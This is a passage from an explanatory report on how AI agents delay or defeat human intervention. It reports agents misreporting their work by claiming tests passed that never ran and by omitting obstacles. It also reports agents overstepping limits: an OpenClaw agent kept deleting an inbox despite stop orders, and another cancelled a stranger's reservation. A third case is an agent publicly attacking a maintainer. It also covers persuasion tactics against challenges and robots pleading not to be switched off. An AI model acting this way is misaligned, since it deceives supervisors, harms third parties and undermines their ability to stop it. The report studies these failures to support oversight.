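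Some of the rejected claims were about outcomes. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched the text of the test files but never ran a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of a project, but the log ended with a command that only displays the project's status. Both reports are short, clear and easy to believe. To catch the errors, a reader would have to notice that an action is missing from the log, which is harder than checking an action the log records.

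Developers do catch some false reports. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes (about 3,600), the agent had misreported its own work, usually by declaring success too early. Misreporting was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit rule and misreading what the developer wanted. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken a rule, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not.

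False reports and faulty code appeared in the same session more often than chance would predict. If that reflects agents claiming that faulty code works, their reports are least reliable when the supervisor most needs them. Misreporting was also more common among episodes from command-line tools (27%), where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, than among those from code editors (20%), where they work alongside the agent.

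Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but agents didn't necessarily misreport more often, because the total number of episodes per developer message fell. Command-line sessions also became more common, which would raise the share by itself. Within each type of tool, the share rose, but the increase could have been due to chance.

Like the incident databases, this count misses errors that nobody noticed, because Tang and colleagues could find a false report only if a developer objected to it in the conversation. It therefore excludes the reports that fooled their readers, which could delay intervention most. The study is also not fully independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, since more than a quarter of its sessions came from the same SWE-chat collection.

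### Estimates before, during and after the work

If an agent's summary can't be trusted, a supervisor might ask for a probability of success instead. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents were overconfident in their estimates of finished work. The team also collected estimates before the agent started and at three points during the work. The table shows the average estimates, and the percentages in the middle columns show how far the agent was through its steps.

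| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell as the work went on, then jumped once it was finished, from 17% to 61% for Claude. Copies that judged unfinished work saw the agent's steps so far, including any false starts, while copies that judged finished work saw only the task and the completed code change.

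The doubt during the work was little use as a warning, because estimates fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A supervisor who intervened whenever an estimate fell would have stopped both kinds.

Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, each difference could be chance, but all three favor the earlier estimates, even though the later ones were made with more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code draws attention away from what made the task hard. In one case, a copy estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not be possible to find the exact name of a browser setting. Another copy estimated 82% after seeing code that looked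 sensible but turned out to fail.

Older chatbots had done something similar. In a Pictionary-style test described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an earlier version of Gemini predicted it would get about 10 of 20 sketches right. It got fewer than one right on average, then estimated it had got more than 14.

Asking the copies to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, lowered the average estimate by 13 to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so a supervisor could have done as well by subtracting the same amount from every estimate. For the other two models, the estimates fell further for bad code, although again this difference could have been due to chance.

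A supervisor who consulted several models and took their agreement as confirmation would usually have been misled too. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Obstacles that newer models leave out

Agents have improved since these tests. Their overconfidence shrinks as they succeed more often, but that alone doesn't make their estimates better at showing which runs have failed.

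Better models don't automatically write more complete reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares the two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' safety testing, has a section called "Blocker Deception".

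An omission of this kind is worse for a supervisor than most of those that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted. She doesn't need a list of the files an agent read, but if it worked out the arrears without the March payments because it couldn't open them, she needs to know that first. If the report leaves this out, every sentence in it could be true and she would still have no reason to intervene.

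OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The models could evidently report many of the obstacles when instructed to, so they had not simply failed to detect them. That makes the problem easier to fix than poor self-knowledge would be, although a supervisor who uses the same model in another product may not have those instructions. Developers could also reward honest reports during training. Tang and colleagues suspect that current rewards favour working code and the appearance of completion, because honesty is harder to measure.

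### How much a good report should reassure

The third premise of the argument for late intervention was that confidence and fluency are only weakly tied to success. Kaddour and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of this for confidence in coding work. Across all their models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher. For successful tasks, 11% of the estimates were below 30%, so at most 89% were 70% or higher. A high estimate was therefore at most about 1.4 times (89/62) as likely for a success as for a failure.

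The housing officer put the chance of trouble at 20%, and she needed a ratio of 2.25 before a good report could justify skipping a ten-minute check. A ratio of 1.4 lowers the chance of trouble only to about 15%. The check would still save her 15 minutes on average, so she should make it. If she believes, as in the original example, that a confident report is five times as likely from an agent on course as from one off course, she is giving the report far more weight than these estimates justify.

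On the long research tasks that Li, Yu and colleagues tested, agents' stated confidence at completion had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for finished code. The tasks and methods differ, since these agents rated their own answers to factual questions, while Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy of the agent review a code change. A supervisor can't assume that because confidence is informative in one kind of work, it will be informative in another.

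The evidence on fluency is more limited. Steyvers and colleagues set the length of the explanations themselves, so their results show how readers respond to length but not whether agents write longer or smoother reports when they succeed. The closest evidence from real sessions is the 1.6-percentage-point difference in omission, which measures how much a report covers, not how well it reads. This difference suggests that a supervisor can't judge the work by how much the agent wrote about it. To find out whether the tests passed, she has to check the log for the test run.

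## Why people stop watching reliable automation

People check a machine's work less once it has worked well for a while, even when checking is easy. For example, one click is usually enough to open the log that shows whether an AI agent ran the tests. People check less even if the machine writes no reports and expresses no confidence. Psychologists first studied this in people who supervised simpler machines, such as autopilots and alarm systems.

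### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking too seldom, while automation bias means letting the machine's output replace other evidence. A complacent housing officer never opens the bank records, but an officer with automation bias may have them open and still believe the agent's total.

Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, the person takes no action because the machine gives no alert. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The officer made an omission error when she didn't act on the dates in the rent file, which the housing agent never queried. If the agent had also told her to send one tenant a final demand, and she had sent it despite a bank statement showing that the tenant had paid, that would have been a commission error.

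Complacency can lead to both kinds of error, since a person who never checks will miss silent failures and follow bad instructions. But some people who follow a wrong instruction do look at the contrary evidence and then discount it or fail to take it in, so checking more often would not help them much.

### Two experiments on missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people with no pilot training steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated system in a flight simulation. The system was supposed to detect and fix engine faults, and participants had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the system fixed the same share of faults in every ten-minute block, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between the two rates.

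People caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. Average reliability was the same in both conditions, so the number of failures can't explain the gap. Constant reliability seems to have led people to look elsewhere.

In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They could evidently recognise a failure when they were looking. This offers little reassurance about supervising an agent, because people usually delegate work to an agent so that they can do something else.

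Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In a simplified flight task, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

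Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by glancing at the gauges or map.

The aid announced 94% of events, but students thought on average that it announced only 81%, so an exaggerated belief in its reliability doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). This is evidence against the idea that people intervene according to how likely they think trouble is. Someone who believes that an aid misses one event in five, and still waits for its announcements, may not look any sooner if its reports are worded less confidently.

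The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer right on the other 12. If a mistake on those 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on the rest, the students would have been better off without the aid.

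### Experience, warnings and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

A second experiment in Skitka's report tested how much warnings help. In it, 144 students did a shorter version of the flight task, alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, every instruction came with the word "Verify".

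Crews followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions after ordinary training and 2.59 after the warning about errors, a drop of about a third. Telling people that they must verify did not reliably help, and neither did the on-screen prompt or a second person. None of these measures reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that, unlike an instruction, a silent failure gives people no occasion to remember the warning.

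The warning partly worked, so the phrase "cannot be prevented" in Parasuraman and Manzey's abstract seems a little too strong if it means that training never helps. But a supervisor can't count on training or experience to remove the problem, and nobody in the second experiment had to stay alert for a full working day.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

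The cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come apart. The satellite signal first dropped out at 12:52, within an hour of departure, and was gone for good by 13:12. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The receiver could no longer correct for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that marking. For the next 33 hours, the map on the main console therefore looked the same as before and showed the ship on its planned track.

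Two safeguards failed because they relied on the same information as the map. The autopilot would have sounded an alarm if the GPS position had differed from its own estimate by more than 200 metres. Without a GPS signal, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. Its small screen displayed "SOL" and "DR", codes that meant it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew the codes, but all testified they had not seen them.

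They had several other chances to discover the error:

| Time | Cue | Time left before grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 13:12 | The receiver chirps for one second and displays the two codes | 33 hours |
| From then on | Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, gives a position increasingly far from the GPS position | Up to 33 hours |
| 10 June, about 19:20 | A radar target passes where the officers expect the first buoy of the shipping lane, but glare prevents them from seeing it | 3 hours |
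| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights not normally visible from the lane | Nearly 2 hours |
| About 21:45 | The master asks about the second buoy, which nobody has seen | 40 minutes |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | Under 15 minutes |
| 22:20 | The ship swerves unexpectedly | 5 minutes |

A depth alarm could also have warned them, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting used in port, instead of the usual three metres at sea.

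The NTSB wrote that the officers were "sailing the map display". The chief officer accepted a radar target as the first buoy because it appeared when and where the map led him to expect it, but it was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer took no action on the lights. He told the master that he had seen the second buoy, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master visited the bridge twice during that watch and each time looked at the same map and plotted positions.

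Complacency best explains the earlier failures, because an officer had to seek out the evidence by checking the receiver's codes or comparing the two navigation systems. But the lookouts reported the later evidence to the second officer, who gave more weight to the map, so checking the map more often would only have reassured him.

Once the ship swerved, the second officer took the wheel and the master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered a hard turn. This took about five minutes, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. If they had done the same in response to the red lights, they would have had well over an hour to spare. The officers had more than a day in which to intervene, but for almost all of that time they didn't notice the problem.

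Supervisors of agents can make the same mistake as the officers who plotted GPS positions by hand. If the housing officer had compared the draft letters with the merged ledger, the two would have matched, because the agent had produced both from the misread dates. To find the error, she needed to compare them with something the agent had not processed, such as the original bank records.

### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

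Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss failures that occur between checks. A miss proves complacency only if the person was checking less often than that rate, which depends on how often failures occur, how serious they are and what else needs attention.

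A simple model shows how much an ideal supervisor could miss. Suppose that a check costs c minutes, that the agent goes wrong r times an hour on average, and that each hour an error goes unnoticed adds m minutes of rework. If she checks every T hours, an error will on average go unnoticed for half that time, so supervision costs her

c/T + r × m × T/2

minutes an hour. The cost is lowest when

T = √(2c / (r × m))

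Watching a more reliable machine less closely can be sensible. If a check takes a supervisor 10 minutes, the agent goes wrong once in 20 hours and each unnoticed hour adds 60 minutes of rework, she should check about every 2 hours 35 minutes. An experiment that counted every error she didn't notice within an hour as a miss would record her missing 61% of them, even though she was checking at the right rate. If the agent became four times as reliable, she should check half as often, and would then miss 81%. This calculation leaves out deadlines after which harm is irreversible, which would usually call for an extra check beforehand.

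The objection is a fair one against the two founding experiments, which counted missed events without establishing how often people should have looked. In Skitka's task, for instance, a gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds, so a student busy with the joystick could miss the abnormal reading between two reasonable glances. The students with the aid also scored better overall, which is consistent with their dividing their attention fairly well.

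One reply is to measure the checking directly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, and counted how many of these each participant viewed. Participants viewed too few to verify the aid's advice, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be among the least thorough. However, this measure compares participants against complete verification, which Moray and Inagaki could argue is not always worth the time.

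The 1993 results also count against the objection. How often people should check automation depends partly on how often it fails, and the average failure rate was the same under constant and variable reliability. It is hard to see why ideal monitors would catch 82% of failures when reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. Varying reliability may give people a good reason to check more, but that doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

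Sometimes the optimal rate of checking doesn't need to be known exactly. The officers of the Royal Majesty plotted a position every hour in the chart room, where the Loran-C receiver was. Reading it would have added little work, and not reading it risked losing the ship. Any plausible optimal rate would have included at least a few comparisons between the plotted position and the Loran-C in 33 hours. The objection also doesn't apply to the red lights, because the second officer already had that information.

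A missed error alone is weak evidence that someone supervising an agent was complacent. The evidence is much stronger if she had skipped an easy, independent check all day.

### How automation wears away its supervisor's skills

A supervisor who notices a problem in time must also know how to respond. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines this ability. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who only monitors has a poorer sense of the current state of the work and gets little practice at it, and gets even less as the system becomes more reliable. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than before, even though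 their skills have declined.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. They cite reports of developers who become "cognitively distant" from code they must review, and of people who stop paying close attention after repeatedly approving requests. They also mention early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions. That finding is weak evidence about oversight because it doesn't show whether those people would be worse at catching a mistake.

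Evidence from medicine is more direct. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. This fits a loss of skill or attention, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in workload or patients could explain some of the drop.

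People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. Supervisors of coding agents need to be able to debug when an agent makes mistakes. The test came soon after a single short task, so it doesn't show what happens over months of work.

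Supervisors who have lost skill take longer to diagnose an error, so they have to notice it sooner to stop it in time. The housing officer needed twenty minutes to trace the fault to the dates. If regular work with the rent records had enabled her to do it in five, she would have stopped the letters at 14:20, ten minutes before they went out, without noticing the problem any earlier.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

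Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor their operation, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Providers must also help these people stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article covers only high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so many everyday agents fall outside it.

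The oversight duty does not yet apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use. Other high-risk systems, mainly those built into regulated products, have until August 2028. The amendment did not change what the duty requires.

Experimental evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias only partly protects against it. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions (commission errors) but missed just as many events when the aid was silent. If a provider only warned supervisors about over-reliance, they might therefore make fewer commission errors but be no less likely to miss an error that the agent never mentions.

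## Agents that keep going and agents that argue back

When a supervisor returns to the agent's work, the agent may already have started the next step, or it may defend what it has done. Both forms of persistence delay intervention, but in different ways.

### Persistence in action and in argument

An agent persists in action when it retries a failed step, works around an obstacle or starts the next step without waiting. The intervention window shrinks while the supervisor is still thinking. Stopping the agent also takes more work, because there is more to undo and more places to look. The housing agent, for example, filled a separate mail queue before anyone had approved the letters, and finding that queue took up part of the ten minutes the officer needed to stop the agent. If the agent had waited after drafting the letters, she could have stopped it within about a minute of her decision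 at 14:25, and no letters would have gone out.

Workarounds can also remove the cues a supervisor depends on. A failed step usually produces an error message, but if the agent finds another route, the supervisor sees a success next. *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. The agent's user was fourth on a gym's waiting list. The agent found that the booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations, tried this on the person in first place, and reported that its user was now third. The stranger had lost the place before the user could object.

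Developers deliberately make agents persistent because an agent that stops at every error is not very useful. Anthropic (2026) added a "/goal" command to its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep the model working until a stated condition is met. With a command like this, a supervisor who does nothing is in effect telling the agent to continue.

An agent persists in argument when it restates its position after a challenge. This doesn't close the intervention window by itself, because the agent can pause its work while it argues. But it makes intervening harder, because the supervisor has to read the defence, look for a flaw and write a reply. If she finds the defence convincing, she will also think it less likely that something is wrong. And if the agent keeps working while it argues, the time she spends on the argument uses up part of the intervention window.

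### The OpenClaw inbox case

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, was the supervisor in the Gmail incident that Wang and colleagues recorded. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had tried her OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that in February 2026, the agent was archiving old mail from some other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

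The real inbox was much larger. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a short summary, which is called compaction. By Yue's account, compaction removed her instruction to wait, and the agent carried on without it. She could not have learned of this risk from weeks of success on the test inbox if, as she implies, that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

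The screenshots she posted, which Willison (2026) and Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, both describe, show the next few minutes:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | Yue asks the agent what is going on and what it is doing |
| By 18:01 | The agent announces a "nuclear option": trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on its keep list |
| 18:01 | Yue: "Do not do that" |
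| 18:02 | Yue: "Stop don't do anything" |
| By 18:03 | The agent sets out to "nuke" the remaining old mail and to keep looping until it has cleared everything |
| 18:03 | Yue: "STOP OPENCLAW" |
| After 18:03 | Yue runs to her computer and kills the processes |

The screenshots don't show how long the agent had been clearing the inbox before Yue noticed. She may have caused some of the delay, and she later said she "got overconfident" after the weeks of success, much as people in the automation experiments stopped checking a system that had been reliable. But she ordered the agent to stop less than two minutes after asking what it was doing. By then she had noticed the problem, understood it well enough and decided what to do. The agent kept deleting after that because her orders had no effect.

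OpenClaw's published code suggests why Yue's three orders failed. The software that runs the agent ends the run itself if an entire message matches an entry on its list of stop phrases. Otherwise, it passes the message to the model as ordinary text. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident, shows that the list had contained only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", alongside a separate "/stop" command. Yue's version probably used this list. If it did, a bare "stop" would have worked, but the extra words in her orders kept them from matching. People naturally add words when a first order has no effect.

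The code change added "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw" to the list. A release that OpenClaw (2026) published within days added "do not do that", and OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three phrases.

Yue's messages might still have worked as ordinary text if the model had read them in time. According to OpenClaw's documentation, current versions normally deliver a message sent during a run only after the tool calls in progress finish, and some settings hold it until the run ends. If one of the agent's commands looped through the mailbox, an order to stop could have waited until the loop finished. A stop control that ends the process directly avoids this delay because the model doesn't have to read a message.

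The case is therefore good evidence that an agent that keeps acting can use up the time people have to intervene, but weak evidence that its persistence makes them slower to intervene.

Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction could still be right, because her question had just repeated it. A model that had lost the instruction could easily have written the same reply. Such an apology is no better evidence of what went wrong than the earlier progress reports.

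### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

In the best-known study of persistence in argument, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues observed consultants at Boston Consulting Group using GPT-4. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output, about 60 each, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies.

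When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model first added statistics and other information that supported it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it appealed more widely to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. For example, it played down its errors, quoted precise-looking figures, or wrote "we" as if it and the consultant were partners. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Randazzo says the danger is that people are either persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output.

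The study documents the model's tactics well, but it can't show that those tactics caused anyone to accept a bad answer. None of the consultants worked with a version of GPT-4 that conceded when challenged, so we can't know how many would have accepted the same recommendation anyway. Some may have accepted it because the extra evidence was good.

The escalation is also hard to interpret. Consultants who were satisfied with the first reply had no reason to keep asking, so the later replies went mainly to people who still disagreed. A longer argument also gives a model more opportunities to use different tactics, even if the model doesn't become more insistent. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. If the 72 were the members of that larger group who chose to check the model's work, they may have been more sceptical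 than the rest.

Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business task had a correct answer. If it had none, the model wasn't necessarily wrong to keep its recommendation, and a business student might have defended the same choice just as firmly. An experiment would need to use questions with known answers and vary how the adviser responds to a challenge. Jones and colleagues come closer by comparing advisers that conceded with advisers that did not.

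In ordinary use, most people don't start such an argument. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Whether the assistant was right made little difference. Users disputed 19.3% of the challenges that a language model judged correct and 23.8% of those it judged incorrect.

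Users who went silent did not necessarily agree, and some had left. Still, if supervisors behave similarly, they will often not object again after an agent defends a mistake, and they will object only slightly more often when the agent is wrong than when it is right.

### Holding firm, giving way and apologising

Language models also have the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model drops a correct answer because someone objects to it, while an overly persistent model keeps a wrong one despite good evidence. Readers can tell which fault a reply shows only if they know whether the first answer was right and whether the objection contained any evidence.

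Researchers have often asked only whether a model changes its answer when challenged. Laban and colleagues (2024) found that models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "Are you sure?". *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) recorded more about each reply. The researchers put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models, producing 32,340 replies. The challenges disputed the facts, the evidence, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge or its right to give advice, or warned that its advice might do harm. Each of these six types came in mild, medium and strong versions. A language model then labelled whether each reply kept the original claim, whose authority it relied on, how it treated the user and what support it offered.

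In their replies, the models kept the original claim in 65% of cases, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. The models differed greatly. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim 0.8% of the time, while a small DeepSeek model did so 40% of the time. So it is no longer safe to assume that a model will back down when someone objects, although some still do.

The tone of a reply did not reliably show whether the model had changed its claim. The models validated the user, for instance with praise or an apology, in 85% of replies. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those, or about one reply in five overall, neither dropped nor softened the original claim. A supervisor who reads "I apologise for the confusion" may think that the agent has corrected its work, and move on. She has to compare the new version with the old one to find out whether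 it has.

The scripted challenges, such as "That's completely false", gave the models no new facts and so no reason to change a correct answer. The 65% therefore doesn't measure stubbornness. The labels are also rough. Two human experts who labelled the same sample agreed 69% of the time on what had happened to the claim, although much of their disagreement was about how far the model had revised it.

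Persistence and sycophancy can occur in the same model. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of objecting from the effect of any answer the user supplies, using small open models and short factual questions. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice, asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two answers, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. But when the model was right, it often changed its answer after the user suggested a plausible wrong one, and a bare "I think that's wrong" could also make it change.

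So an objection without evidence rarely corrected a mistake and sometimes introduced one. A supervisor who suspects an error but doesn't know the right answer therefore can't rely on objecting alone, but she may not need the whole answer. In another of Tran's tests, a single retrieved sentence that contained the answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while a sentence without it fixed at most 12%. The models tested are much smaller than the ones behind leading agents, which may use partial evidence better. Even so, the housing officer would do better to paste in one bank record with the correct date than to ask the agent whether it was sure. The record would also give her an independent check if the agent didn't change its answer.

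### Robots that object to being switched off

The chatbot studies recorded only what people and models wrote, but two experiments with robots measured how long a machine's objection delays someone who wants to stop it.

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind with a small talking robot for eight minutes. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions, and was either agreeable or insistent about taking its turn. An experimenter then told participants over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, which they knew would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot immediately begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. The table shows the average number of seconds from the instruction until the robot was off:

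| | Agreeable robot | Less agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 | 11.8 |

All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off, but they took almost three times as long when it had been both helpful and pleasant. Each group had only 8 to 11 people, and times varied widely within groups. The experiment shows that the robot's competence and manner affected the delay, but it can't show whether begging did, because the robot begged in every condition.

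Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested how 85 people responded when a robot objected to being switched off. Participants did two tasks with Nao, a humanoid robot that was either chatty or businesslike. The researchers then told them they could switch it off if they wanted to, as The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) explains. For about half of them, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and begged, "Please do not switch me off!"

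Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot*. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no objection. People delayed longest when a businesslike robot objected, perhaps because the plea was unexpected.

These experiments provide the clearest causal evidence that an objection can delay people, but the situation they tested is very different from supervising an agent. Neither robot was doing any harm, and leaving it on had no bad consequences. Horstmann's participants had explicit permission to leave the robot on, which makes the 13 refusals less surprising. A supervisor who knows that wrong letters will go out at 14:30 has a much stronger reason to act. An extra 20 seconds also would not have mattered to the housing officer.

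### When the agent is right

An agent that always gave way would be no safer. Suppose the housing agent had read every date correctly. The officer sees a tenant on the arrears list, remembers that he paid on 3 April and tells the agent to remove him, but the bank returned the payment two days later. A sycophantic agent would delete a real debt, whereas a better one would tell her that the payment had bounced and point to the line in the bank statement, which she could check in a minute.

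The line in the statement gives the supervisor a reason to believe the agent, because she would be unlikely to find it if the agent were wrong. Pressure works about equally well whether the agent is right or wrong. An agent can apologise, praise her judgement or repeat its conclusion more firmly in either case, so none of these should change her estimate of how likely it is that something is wrong.

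An agent can also pressure people by making it more unpleasant for them to disagree. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, closed a code contribution that appeared to come from an OpenClaw agent. The agent's account responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The post argued that he should judge the code and not its author. That is debatable, but a public attack on his reputation would have been just as unpleasant for him if the code had been bad. Willison, who recounts the episode, notes that some people doubted how far the agent had acted on its own.

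Reasons are harder to distinguish from pressure when an agent gives many of them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the consultant study, describes GPT-4 flooding users with data and analyses they had not requested. Each figure might be checkable, but ten five-minute checks take 50 minutes, and the housing officer had only 30 left when she opened the draft letter. An agent with a good case should start with the evidence most likely to settle the question.

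An agent might warn its supervisor, "If you stop now, 4,000 records will be left half converted." The warning is useful if it is true, because she needs to know what stopping will do, but a false or exaggerated one could frighten her out of a necessary intervention. She can judge it better if the agent also identifies the records and the next point at which it could stop safely.

Even an agent that is right can stop acting while it explains why it disagrees and waits for a response. The pause usually just delays the work if the agent is right, and it gives people time to intervene if the agent is wrong. An agent can't reliably tell whether it is right, since the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were often highly confident about work that had failed. An agent that kept going whenever it was confident would therefore continue through many of its own mistakes. The main exception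 is a task that is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a live database, where the agent should continue only to the nearest safe stopping point.

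## When people overrule a machine's advice, and when they should not

An override is a person's decision to act against a machine's advice or dismiss its warning. The housing officer would have overridden an agent that was right if she had insisted on taking the tenant with the bounced payment off the arrears list.

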